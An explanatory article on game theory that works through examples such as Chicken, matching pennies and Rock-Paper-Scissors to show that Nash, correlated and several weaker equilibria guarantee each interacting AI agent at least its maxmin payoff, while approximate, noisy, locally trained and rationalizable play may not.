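# Whether equilibrium among interacting AI agents guarantees each agent its maxmin payoff

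## Payoffs, guarantees and equilibrium

In game theory, an agent's maxmin value is the highest average payoff it can secure by its own choices, whatever the other agents do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It is not obvious that every agent in an equilibrium receives at least its maxmin value. This matters in practice when AI agents that work for different people or firms bid, negotiate or compete for the same computing resources, because each person or firm (the agent's principal) has reason to ask how little its agent might earn once everyone's behaviour has settled.

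### Agents, actions and payoffs

Here, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and has an objective by which to rank the results. Game theorists usually call it a "player". *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), whose definitions the field still uses, defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. In the simplest case, a pure strategy is a single action, and the agents all act without seeing one another's choices. The same definition covers longer interactions if a pure strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every situation that might arise.

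A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves the agent's objective. It need not be money, and the objective need not be selfish. Nachbar (2023) notes in *Game Theory Basics I* that an altruist's payoff can include what others receive. When outcomes depend on chance, the payoff is the expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The scale is a matter of convention, because doubling all of one agent's payoffs, or adding ten to each, changes none of its choices and changes everything it can get or guarantee in the same way. It therefore makes sense to compare an agent's equilibrium payoff with the payoff that same agent could secure, even when different agents' payoffs can't be compared.

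Agents may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions with set probabilities. Suppose a win in Rock-Paper-Scissors counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An agent that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent that always plays paper, but an agent that plays each action with probability one third averages 0 against any opponent.

A strategy profile lists one strategy for each agent. An agent's best response is a strategy that earns it the highest expected payoff given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every agent's strategy is a best response to the rest. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if agents may mix. Rock-Paper-Scissors has exactly one, in which both agents play each move with probability 1/3, but many games have several.

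If an agent mixes between two actions in equilibrium, both must give it the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would gain by dropping the worse one. This condition makes equilibria easier to find.

### Two readings of "worst-case payoff"

People use "worst-case payoff" for two different numbers. The table below, from the lecture-note chapter *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, lists only one agent's payoffs. That agent chooses the row, top or bottom, and another agent chooses the column.

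| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bottom | 6 | 2 | 1 |

On the first reading, the worst case is the lowest entry in the table, which is 1. Guaranteeing the row agent this payoff is trivial, because it would receive at least 1 even if it chose by accident or tried to do badly.

The second reading takes the agent's own choice into account. Top has a worst case of 3 and bottom has a worst case of 1, so by playing top the agent secures 3. Mixing secures a little more. If the agent plays top with probability 0.8 and bottom with probability 0.2, it averages 3.6 against left, 3.6 against middle and 4.2 against right. More weight on top would lower the result against left, and less would lower the result against middle, so 3.6 is the most it can secure. This is the agent's maxmin value. In symbols, for agent i,

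vᵢ = max over sᵢ of [ min over a₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ]

where sᵢ ranges over the agent's own mixed strategies, a₋ᵢ over the combinations of actions open to the others, and uᵢ is the agent's expected payoff. One reads the formula from the inside out: for each strategy of one's own, find the most damaging thing the others could do, and then choose the strategy for which that damage is smallest. A strategy that achieves the maximum is a maxmin strategy. Textbooks also call vᵢ the security level or safety level, and "the floor" is a convenient short name.

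In their course slides *Maxmin Strategies*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that a conservative agent might play a maxmin strategy, as might a paranoid one who believes that everyone is out to get him. The guarantee holds whatever the agent's reason for playing the strategy, and whether the opponents are hostile, careless or pursuing their own interests.

The minimum in the formula covers the others' actions but not their mixtures. When there is one other agent, including mixtures would not change the minimum, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against the actions in it, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. The calculation is then a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely. It finds the probabilities that make v as large as possible, where the agent's expected payoff must be at least v against every action of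 the other agent. The calculation uses only the agent's own payoffs, so a principal can work out its agent's floor without knowing the other agents' objectives.

### Two agents and one resource

Suppose two software agents each need exclusive use of the same machine. Each can yield (wait) or go (seize the machine at once). If both yield, they agree on a schedule and each gets a payoff of 2. If one goes while the other yields, the one that goes gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both go, their jobs collide and both get 0. Game theorists call this game Chicken. The payoffs come from *Non-Cooperative Games*, a set of lecture notes with the same title as Nash's paper. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

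| | Second agent yields | Second agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| First agent yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| First agent goes | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The lowest payoff for either agent is 0, but each can guarantee itself 1 by yielding. An agent that yields gets 2 or 1, while one that goes may get 0. No mixture of the two guarantees more than 1. Suppose the first agent yields with probability p. If the second agent yields, the first expects 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, which is never less than 2. If the second agent goes, the first expects 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. The worst case is therefore p, which is largest when p = 1. Yielding for certain is the only maxmin strategy, and the maxmin value is 1. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the second agent.

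The game has two equilibria in pure strategies. In each, one agent goes and gets 3 while the other yields and gets 1. Neither can gain by switching, because the agent that goes would drop to 2 and the agent that yields would drop to 0. The other two outcomes are not equilibria. If both yield, either agent could get 3 instead of 2 by going, and if both go, either could get 1 instead of 0 by yielding.

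The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. If the second agent yields with probability q, the first agent expects 2q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + q, from yielding and 3q from going. The two are equal when q is one half. The same calculation applies with the roles reversed, so each agent yields with probability one half. Each of the four outcomes then has probability one quarter, and each agent's expected payoff is (2 + 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1.5.

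An agent in this game can thus earn 3, 1.5 or 1 in equilibrium. Its maxmin payoff is 1, so each equilibrium gives it at least that much.

If both agents play their maxmin strategies, both yield and each gets 2, which is more than its maxmin payoff, but the outcome is not an equilibrium. *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* contains a more extreme version of Chicken. Each agent gets 100 if both yield and 0 if they collide, and if only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 101. Each agent would still gain by going if it expected the other to yield, though the case for caution looks strong because going risks 100 to gain 1. Nachbar makes the more general criticism that security strategies ignore the other player's actual incentives. Although an agent can guarantee itself its maxmin value, that value is a poor forecast of what agents will do.

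The floor and the equilibria also depend on different features of the payoff table, which makes it less clear that one should constrain the other. An agent's best response depends only on how the payoffs of its own actions compare, given what the other agent does. Adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs against one particular action of the other agent therefore leaves every equilibrium unchanged, but it can change the floor. Suppose that the machine's operator pays the first agent a compensation of 10 whenever the second agent goes. Against an agent that goes, the first agent now gets 11 by yielding and 10 by going. It still prefers to yield against an agent that goes and to go against an agent that yields, so the three equilibria are the same. But the second agent now hurts it most by yielding, so the first agent's maxmin strategy changes from yielding to going, and its maxmin value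 rises from 1 to 3. Its equilibrium payoffs become 3, 6.5 and 11, the lowest of which again equals the floor.

### The minimax theorem, and where it stops

For one class of games, mathematicians settled the relation between equilibrium and the floor before Nash defined equilibrium in general. A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one agent gains the other loses, so that their payoffs always add up to zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite game of this kind

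max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ]

where x and y are the two agents' mixed strategies and u is the first agent's expected payoff. The left side is the first agent's maxmin value. The right side is its minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the other agent can hold it if it best-responds. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. Jackson and colleagues give the version that matters here: in any Nash equilibrium of such a game, each player receives exactly its maxmin value. The strategies match as well as the payoffs. Baez, in *Game Theory (Part 17)*, proves step by step that both players in a zero-sum equilibrium must be using maxmin strategies.

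The course slides use a penalty kick as an example. The payoffs are the probabilities of scoring and of saving, which add up to one, and a constant sum works just as well as a zero sum. The kicker scores with probability 0.6 when both players choose left, 0.7 when both choose right, 0.8 when the kicker chooses left and the goalkeeper right, and 0.9 when the kicker chooses right and the goalkeeper left. A kicker who chooses each side half the time scores with probability 0.75 whichever way the goalkeeper goes. A goalkeeper who goes left a quarter of the time holds the kicker to 0.75 whichever side the kicker chooses. So 0.75 is the most the kicker can guarantee, and it is also the kicker's equilibrium payoff.

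When two agents' interests are exactly opposed, neither can get more than its maxmin value in equilibrium. Each agent's best response to the other's strategy is also the reply that harms the other most. Since both agents best-respond in equilibrium, each receives the worst-case payoff of the strategy it plays, and no strategy has a worst-case payoff above the maxmin value. *Strictly Competitive Games*, the next chapter of the lecture notes that supplied the first table, calls this result the Upper Bound Lemma.

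This argument caps each agent's equilibrium payoff at its maxmin payoff only because the agents' interests are opposed. In Chicken their interests are partly shared, since both lose from a collision, and two of the three equilibrium payoffs exceed the maxmin payoff. The difference can be large, as in the version of Battle of the Sexes that Nachbar uses, where two agents gain only by choosing the same one of two options. Matching on the first option pays the first agent 8 and the second 10, matching on the other reverses these payoffs, and a mismatch pays both nothing. Each agent's maxmin payoff is 40/9, or about 4.4, while each of the two pure equilibria pays one agent 8 and the other 10. In a third equilibrium, both agents mix and often fail to match, and each gets exactly 40/9.

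Shared interests do not always produce a gap between equilibrium and maxmin payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It pays each agent 1, which is also the maxmin payoff, because defecting guarantees at least 1 and no strategy guarantees more.

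Outside zero-sum games, an agent's payoff can also depend on which equilibrium is played. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, the note that introduced the general concept, remarked that any two equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, "but this need not occur in general." In Chicken, an agent may do three times as well in one equilibrium as in another. A guarantee about equilibrium is therefore of little use to a principal unless it covers every equilibrium.

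### The question in exact form

In a finite game with any number of agents and any mixture of shared and opposed interests, does every Nash equilibrium s*, pure or mixed, give each agent i a payoff uᵢ(s*) at least as high as its maxmin payoff vᵢ?

If the answer is yes, a principal that knows only its own agent's payoffs can compute vᵢ and use it as a lower bound on what the agent earns in every equilibrium, including those nobody has found. This would be useful because a game can have a great many equilibria. Nachbar gives a family of two-player games in which each player has L strategies and the game has 2ᴸ − 1 equilibria, or 1,023 when L is ten. The bound would apply to expected payoffs, not to single encounters. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, each agent has an expected payoff of 1.5 but gets 0 one time in four. The principal could also conclude that the agents are not in equilibrium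 if its agent's expected payoff is below vᵢ.

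## Why stable play pays each agent at least its maxmin value

In a finite game, every Nash equilibrium gives every agent at least its maxmin value, regardless of how many agents there are or how much their interests conflict. The proof is short and uses only a small part of the definition of equilibrium, so it also works for several weaker kinds of stability.

### The proof

Let s* be any Nash equilibrium and i any agent. Let s*₋ᵢ be the other agents' strategies in s*, and let mᵢ be a maxmin strategy for agent i.

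1. Agent i could switch to mᵢ while the others carry on as before. A maxmin strategy always exists in a finite game, because a strategy's worst-case payoff varies continuously with its probabilities, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum.
2. The switch would pay at least vᵢ. By definition, mᵢ averages at least vᵢ against every combination of actions open to the others. If the others mix, agent i's payoff is an average over such combinations, so it is still at least vᵢ. In symbols, uᵢ(mᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ.
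3. In equilibrium no switch pays more than staying put, so uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(mᵢ, s*₋ᵢ).
4. Therefore uᵢ(s*) ≥ vᵢ.

Some definitions of Nash equilibrium, such as the one in *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (Babichenko, 2014), require only that no agent can gain by switching to a single action, whereas mᵢ may be a mixture of actions. The proof still works because a mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so if no single action beats the equilibrium payoff, no mixture does.

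*Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* reaches the same result through the minmax value. Its Lower Bound Lemma states that an agent's maxmin value is at most its minmax value, which is at most its payoff in any Nash equilibrium. The first inequality holds because an agent can do at least as well if it knows what the others will do before it chooses. The second holds because the minmax value is the agent's payoff when it best-responds to the strategies that hurt it most. In equilibrium the agent also best-responds, and the others' strategies can't hurt it more than those.

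Game theorists call a strategy profile individually rational if it gives every agent at least its maxmin value. They treat the individual rationality of equilibria as a routine result. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) states it as a lemma and omits the proof as standard. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) derives it in one sentence from the fact that each agent's strategy is optimal given the others'.

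The proof doesn't depend on the other agents' payoffs or on whether they are best-responding. Step 3 needs only agent i's own strategy to be a best response. An agent that best-responds therefore gets at least its floor even if the others act at random or by mistake. If it doesn't best-respond, it can fall below its floor even when all the others do. The test at the end of the previous section therefore also shows whether a principal's own agent is at fault. If the agent's expected payoff is below vᵢ, the principal can conclude both that the agents are not in equilibrium and that its own agent is failing to best-respond.

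The proof also explains why a side payment can change an agent's maxmin value without raising it above the agent's equilibrium payoff. In the earlier example, the machine's operator paid the first agent 10 whenever the second agent went. This payment depends only on the second agent's action, so it adds the same expected amount to the first agent's payoff whether the first agent keeps its strategy or switches. Step 3 is therefore unaffected, and step 2 applies to whichever strategy is now the maxmin strategy.

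### The three equilibria of Chicken

In Chicken, the maxmin strategy is to yield with certainty, and the maxmin value is 1. The table lists the three quantities compared in the proof.

| Agent's position | Equilibrium payoff | Payoff after switching to yield for certain | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes while the other yields | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Yields while the other goes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixes, as the other does | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

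The numbers never rise from left to right, as steps 2 and 3 require. The agent that goes would lose 1 by switching to yielding, but would still get more than its floor because the other agent is yielding. The agent that mixes is indifferent between its two actions, so yielding for certain also gives it 1.5, which is more than its floor because the other agent goes only half the time.

The agent that yields while the other goes gets exactly 1, which is its maxmin value vᵢ. It is playing its maxmin strategy, and the other agent is taking the action that hurts it most. The other agent goes because that is its best response to an agent that yields, not because it is trying to hurt it. This case shows that the general bound cannot be raised, because the yielding agent gets no more than vᵢ.

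### When play is only nearly stable

Algorithms that compute equilibria usually stop at an approximate equilibrium. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) defines this in the usual way, as play in which no agent can gain more than ε by switching to another action. Step 3 then becomes uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(mᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ε. Step 2 is unchanged, so the agent gets at least vᵢ − ε.

In an ε-equilibrium, an agent's payoff can be a full ε below its maxmin value. For example, suppose that in Chicken the second agent always goes, while the first yields with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. The first agent earns 0.9 and could earn 1 by always yielding. The second agent earns 2.7 by going and would earn 1.9 by yielding, so going is its best response. Neither agent can gain more than 0.1 by changing its strategy, so this is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.1, and the first agent's payoff is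 0.1 below its maxmin value of 1.

Whether ε is small depends on the scale of the agent's payoffs, because both are in the same units. An ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the floor in Chicken, but it would be negligible if every payoff were a thousand times larger. A principal that relies on an approximate equilibrium should compare ε with the gap between its agent's floor and the payoffs too low for the principal to accept.

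### The one switch that matters

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, but the proof requires only that the agent cannot gain by switching to its maxmin strategy. Any kind of stability that meets this condition therefore gives the agent at least its maxmin value.

An ordinary test of equilibrium holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, so its result may not apply if they react to a switch. Unlike other switches, a switch to the maxmin strategy guarantees the agent at least vᵢ however they react. The next section covers agents that reason differently, by treating their own choice as evidence about the others' choices.

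### Agents that follow recommendations

In a correlated equilibrium, agents coordinate through shared or related information. Babichenko describes the standard model, in which a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that all the agents know and privately recommends to each agent its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, after seeing its recommendation, can gain by departing from it when the others follow theirs.

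The two software agents that need the same machine could use such a scheduling service. Suppose it never recommends a collision and recommends each of the other three outcomes with probability 1/3: both yield, only the first goes, or only the second goes.

An agent told to go knows that the other was told to yield. Going gives it 3 and yielding gives it 2, so it goes. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go. Yielding gives it (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 on average, and going gives it (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. Neither agent can gain by deviating from its recommendation, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Each agent's average payoff is (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2, which is twice its maxmin value and more than the 1.5 it gets when the two agents mix independently.

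The tie after a recommendation to yield comes from these particular payoffs. Nachbar uses the same three-way distribution for a Chicken game with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In that game, an agent told to yield expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from going, so it does better by complying.

Every correlated equilibrium gives each agent an expected payoff of at least vᵢ, because an agent can always ignore its recommendation and play its maxmin strategy. That strategy guarantees at least vᵢ against every combination of the others' actions, so it does not matter that those actions are correlated. After any recommendation, the maxmin strategy would still give the agent at least vᵢ, and following the recommendation gives at least as much as any alternative. In the example, an agent expects 3 after one recommendation and 1.5 after the other, both above its maxmin value of 1.

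A correlated equilibrium can arise without an actual mediator. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that one arises whenever the agents share a common prior and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected payoff. Sharing a common prior means that the probabilities they assign differ only because their information differs. Under these conditions, each agent gets at least its maxmin value, even if none of them knows what the others will do.

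Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker concept. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) credits Moulin and Vial with introducing it in 1978. Each agent must decide, before seeing its recommendation, whether to follow it or commit to a fixed action. The distribution is stable if no agent gains by committing. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) describes the coarse version as ruling out only departures that do not depend on the signal.

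The agent is still guaranteed its maxmin value because the maxmin strategy does not depend on the signal. If following the recommendations gives the agent at least as high a payoff as every fixed action, it also gives at least as high a payoff as any mixture of fixed actions, including the maxmin strategy. The guarantee now applies only to the agent's average payoff over all the recommendations it might receive.

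Rock-Paper-Scissors shows the difference, which Chicken can't because the two concepts coincide when each agent has only two actions. Suppose a mediator chooses among three pairs of recommendations with equal probability: rock for the first agent and paper for the second, paper for the first and rock for the second, or scissors for both. Each agent then wins, loses and ties equally often, so its average payoff is 0, which equals its floor. Each agent also plays each move one third of the time, so an opponent that committed in advance to any single move would also average 0. Neither agent gains by committing, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But an agent told to play rock can infer that its opponent will play paper. If it complies, it is certain to get −1, which is below its floor.

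The coarse version is important for learning agents, because the average play of agents with low regret approaches it.

### When one agent commits first

In the games so far, all the agents choose without seeing what the others have chosen. Shah's *CSC304 Lecture 6* describes a game in which a leader first commits to a strategy, possibly mixed, and tells the follower what it is. The leader cannot back out, and the follower then best-responds. The leader anticipates this response and chooses the commitment that gives it the highest payoff.

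The follower gets at least its maxmin value by the original argument, since it best-responds to a strategy it knows. Step 3 does not apply directly to the leader, because the leader's strategy need not be a best response to the follower's. But the leader could commit to its maxmin strategy, which guarantees it at least vᵢ however the follower responds, so its best commitment also gives it at least vᵢ.

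Chicken shows how uneven the result can be. If the leader commits to yielding with probability p, the follower yields as long as p is below one half, where its two actions give it the same expected payoff. The leader then gets 3 − p, so its best commitment is p = 0, or always going. It gets 3 and the follower gets 1, which is exactly the follower's maxmin value. In this game the leader's commitment is also a best response to the follower's yielding, so the outcome is one of the Nash equilibria.

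In other games, the leader would like to change its strategy after the follower responds but can no longer do so. The leader still gets at least its maxmin value, because it could have chosen a maxmin strategy at the start.

### When beliefs are wrong

Real agents often have mistaken beliefs about how others would react to actions they have never tried. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a kind of stability that allows for such mistakes. Each agent best-responds to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. They can be wrong about situations that never arise, since the agent never sees evidence against them.

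For example, in a market-entry game from Nachbar, a firm decides whether to enter a market with one established seller. If the firm stays out, it gets 0 and the seller gets 35. If it enters, the seller can accept the competition, which pays each of them 15, or start a price war, which pays each −1. Suppose the seller would accept the competition, but the firm expects a price war. The firm stays out, gets 0 and never discovers its mistake. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the firm would gain 15 by entering.

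The firm still gets its floor, which is also 0, because staying out guarantees 0 and entering risks −1. The general argument has two parts:

- The agent is right about what its current strategy earns, because that depends only on things it observes.
- The agent believes that no switch would pay more, and this includes the switch to its maxmin strategy. However mistaken it is about the others, it can't believe that the maxmin strategy would pay less than vᵢ, because that strategy pays at least vᵢ against anything they might do.

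The agent's actual payoff is therefore at least vᵢ, even if wrong beliefs make it miss a possible payoff of 15.

The argument fails if agents do not observe the results of their own play. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that self-confirming equilibrium is meant for settings where players see how the game ended each time. Suppose two agents in Chicken never learn whether their jobs collided. Each goes because it believes the other yields. Each thinks it is earning 3, but both are earning 0, which is below their maxmin value of 1. Each is best-responding to its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them.

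Reasoning alone does not prevent collisions in Chicken. Nachbar describes a process that deletes every strategy that is never a best response to anything the others might do, then repeats on the remaining strategies until no more can be deleted. The strategies that survive are called rationalizable. In Chicken both strategies survive, because yielding is the best response to going and going is the best response to yielding. Two agents can therefore reason correctly about each other's incentives and still collide. Each expects at least 1 under its own beliefs, as any best-responding agent must, but their beliefs cannot both be right. A common prior, as in Aumann's result, would rule out each agent being certain that the other will yield while both always go.

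### When an agent acts on the wrong payoffs

An agent's play may also be stable under payoffs that differ from its true ones. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* studies players who group some payoffs together and treat them as equal. Suppose that both agents in Chicken treat payoffs of 0 and 1 as equal. If both go, neither sees any benefit in yielding, so a collision is an equilibrium of the game as they perceive it. But both agents' true payoffs are below their maxmin values.

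The paper restores the guarantee by also requiring that no player can gain, in true payoffs, by changing how it groups them. The collision fails this requirement. A player getting less than its maxmin value could stop grouping payoffs and play with its true ones. By the ordinary result, it would then get at least its maxmin value in any Nash equilibrium of the new game, so it would gain from the change. This holds even if the other player keeps grouping payoffs, because the first player's maxmin value depends only on its own payoffs.

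Equilibrium therefore guarantees a minimum payoff as measured by the objective the AI agent acts on. If the principal designs an objective that treats a serious loss and a minor one as the same, equilibrium does not guarantee the principal's own minimum payoff unless the principal is willing and able to correct the objective.

### Agents that choose noisily

The floor can fail when an agent's choices are stable but are not best responses. Economists often model people as choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best one. In the logit form of this model, an agent that expects U(a) from action a chooses it with probability

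exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(b))

where the sum runs over all its actions b. The number λ is the agent's precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. A quantal response equilibrium is a profile in which every agent chooses in this way and the expected payoffs are correct given the others' probabilities.

Consider an agent that chooses between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0, whatever the other agents do. Its maxmin value is 1, because it can always take the 1. With precision 1, it takes the 1 with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, so its expected payoff is also about 0.73. It would earn more by always taking the 1, but in the model it still takes the 0 about 27% of the time.

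An agent with n actions that follows the logit rule with precision λ loses at most (ln n)/λ compared with its best action. This is because logit probabilities maximise expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy, or randomness, of the choice, and entropy ranges from 0 for a certain choice to at most ln n. A quantal response equilibrium is therefore an approximate equilibrium, with ε equal to the largest of these bounds across the agents, and each agent gets at least its maxmin value vᵢ minus its own bound of (ln n)/λ. With two actions and precision 1, the bound is 0.69, while the loss in the example is 0.27. At precision 5, the same agent takes the payoff of 1 with probability 0.993 and loses less than 0.01.

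An agent that chooses noisily can still earn at least its maxmin value. In Chicken, the profile in which both agents yield half the time is a quantal response equilibrium at every precision, because each agent expects the same payoff from both actions and so chooses them equally often. Each earns 1.5, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

### Agents that stop at a local peak

Many AI systems improve by gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its payoff. Training stops when no small change helps. When every agent has reached such a point, the agents are in a local equilibrium, where an agent's payoff can be far below its maxmin value.

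Suppose a policy has one parameter θ between 0 and 5, and its payoff is the same whatever the other agents do. The payoff rises from 0 at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 1, falls back to 0 at θ = 2 and then rises steadily to 3 at θ = 5. The agent's maxmin value is 3, since it can guarantee that payoff by setting θ to 5. But gradient ascent starting at θ = 0.5 climbs to θ = 1 and stops there with a payoff of 1, because reaching a better policy would mean passing through policies with lower payoffs.

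If an agent's parameters are the probabilities of a mixed strategy, its expected payoff against fixed opponents is a linear function of them, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. A strategy that no small change can improve is therefore a best response and pays at least the maxmin value. In a neural network, the weights affect the probabilities nonlinearly, so the payoff can have local maxima that are not global. A developer therefore can't infer from the end of training that the agent gets at least its maxmin value, and would have to test the trained policy directly against a maxmin strategy or a strategy with a known worst case.

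The table collects the results.

| Kind of stability | Does the floor hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Yes | Switching to the maxmin strategy does not pay |
| Approximate equilibrium | Within ε | The switch gains at most ε |
| Correlated equilibrium | Yes, after every recommendation | The agent could ignore what it has seen and play its maxmin strategy |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Yes, on average over recommendations | The agent could commit to its maxmin strategy in advance |
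| Leader and follower | Yes, for both | The leader could commit to its maxmin strategy, and the follower best-responds |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Yes, if agents observe how play ends | The agent knows what it earns and can't believe the maxmin strategy would pay less than vᵢ |
| Rationalizable play | No | The agent may be wrong about what it is earning |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Only within (ln n)/λ | The agent keeps choosing worse actions some of the time |
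| Local equilibrium | No | The agent tests only small changes, and the maxmin strategy may be far away |

### Payoffs above the floor do not imply stability

An outcome can pay each agent at least its maxmin value without being an equilibrium. When both agents in Chicken yield, for example, each gets twice its maxmin value, but either could do better by not yielding.

If every agent plays a maxmin strategy, every agent gets at least its maxmin value, whether or not the profile is an equilibrium. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) use this to question a common argument that Nash equilibrium is preferable to cautious play because it gives each player at least its maxmin value. They object that this argument compares equilibrium payoffs with what a cautious player is guaranteed, when it should compare them with what cautious players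 actually get. They prove that in some two-player games both players do strictly better by playing maxmin strategies than in any Nash equilibrium.

They show that if both players have at least three actions and neither plays a pure strategy in a given equilibrium, side payments can make a maxmin profile strictly better for both players than that equilibrium. These payments depend only on the opponent's action and leave the equilibrium and its payoffs unchanged. Rock-Paper-Scissors meets these conditions. Suppose each agent loses an extra 4 whenever its opponent plays rock and gains an extra 2 whenever its opponent plays paper or scissors. The row agent's payoffs are then as follows, and the column agent's are the mirror image.

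| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| Paper | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Scissors | −5 | 3 | 2 |

The side payments do not affect best responses, so the only equilibrium is still for both agents to play each move with probability 1/3, which pays each of them 0. The worst thing an opponent can do is play rock, and paper is the best reply to rock, so paper is the maxmin strategy and the floor is −3. If both agents play paper, each gets 2, which is well above the floor and better for both than the equilibrium. But this outcome is unstable, because either agent could get 3 by switching to scissors. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also show that whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there are some games of this kind in which the ranking survives any sufficiently small change in the payoffs.

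Babichenko proves a partial converse about rules that select outcomes in every game. Such a rule selects only equilibria if it pays each agent at least what that agent can secure with a single action and makes the same selection after someone adds side payments of the kind just described. The rule should ignore these payments because they do not change what any agent has reason to do.

Suppose a rule selects a profile in which some agent would gain by switching to action a. For each combination of the others' actions, we add a side payment that cancels what a would have earned the agent. Action a now pays 0 whatever the others do, so the agent's maxmin value is at least 0. The selected profile originally paid the agent less than a would have, so with the same side payment it pays less than 0. The rule must still select this profile, which now pays the agent less than its maxmin value.

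In Chicken, suppose both agents yield. The first agent would do better by going, which gives it 3 if the second yields and 0 if the second goes. If we subtract 3 from the first agent's payoff whenever the second yields, going gives the first agent 0 in either case. Its maxmin value is then 0, but it gets −1 when both yield. The three Nash equilibria remain equilibria after the subtraction, and they give the first agent 0, 0 and 1. In general, a Nash equilibrium gives every agent at least its maxmin value after any adjustment to its payoffs that depends only on the other agents' actions. For any other profile, some adjustment of this kind leaves an agent with less than its maxmin value.

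## How randomness, observation and coordinated opponents change the floor

An agent's maxmin value depends on both the payoff table and whether the other agents can predict the agent's random draws. In games with three or more agents, the payoff that equilibrium guarantees also depends on whether the others can coordinate their own draws. The theorem holds in all these cases, but the guaranteed payoff can be much lower in some than in others.

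### Private randomness in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails. The first agent wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the second agent's payoffs are the reverse.

The first agent's pure floor, the highest payoff it can guarantee without randomizing, is −1, because the second agent might choose the opposite side. If the first agent chooses each side with probability one half, it averages 0 whatever the second agent does. No mixture guarantees more, because a second agent that also chooses each side half the time holds it to 0. Its maxmin value, or mixed floor, is therefore 0.

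Mixing secures 0 only if the opponent acts without knowing the result of the draw. Most software computes its "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. An opponent with the agent's program, inputs and seed can run the program first, see that it chooses heads, and choose tails.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate an AI agent before playing against it. It distinguishes a simulation that reveals only the agent's probabilities from one that reveals the action it will draw. Against a robot that plays each move of Rock-Paper-Scissors one third of the time, the first kind is useless and the second lets the simulating player win every round. The same is true of matching pennies. A principal could publish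 its agent's mixed strategy without lowering the floor, because the maxmin payoff is already calculated against the most damaging reply to that strategy, but it would have to keep the draw secret.

When the opponent knows the draw, a mixed strategy only averages the worst cases of its separate actions, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The most the agent can secure is then its pure floor,

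max over aᵢ of [ min over a₋ᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ]

where aᵢ ranges over the agent's single actions. In matching pennies this is −1. The theorem still applies to the game with prediction, in which the opponent's strategy is a rule that gives a reply to each possible draw. Its best rule is always to choose the opposite side, so every equilibrium pays the first agent −1, which is exactly its new floor.

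The floor falls in proportion to how often the opponent learns the agent's draw. If the opponent learns it with probability q and otherwise knows nothing about it, an agent that mixes evenly averages −1 when the opponent learns the draw and 0 when it doesn't, so the agent's floor is −q.

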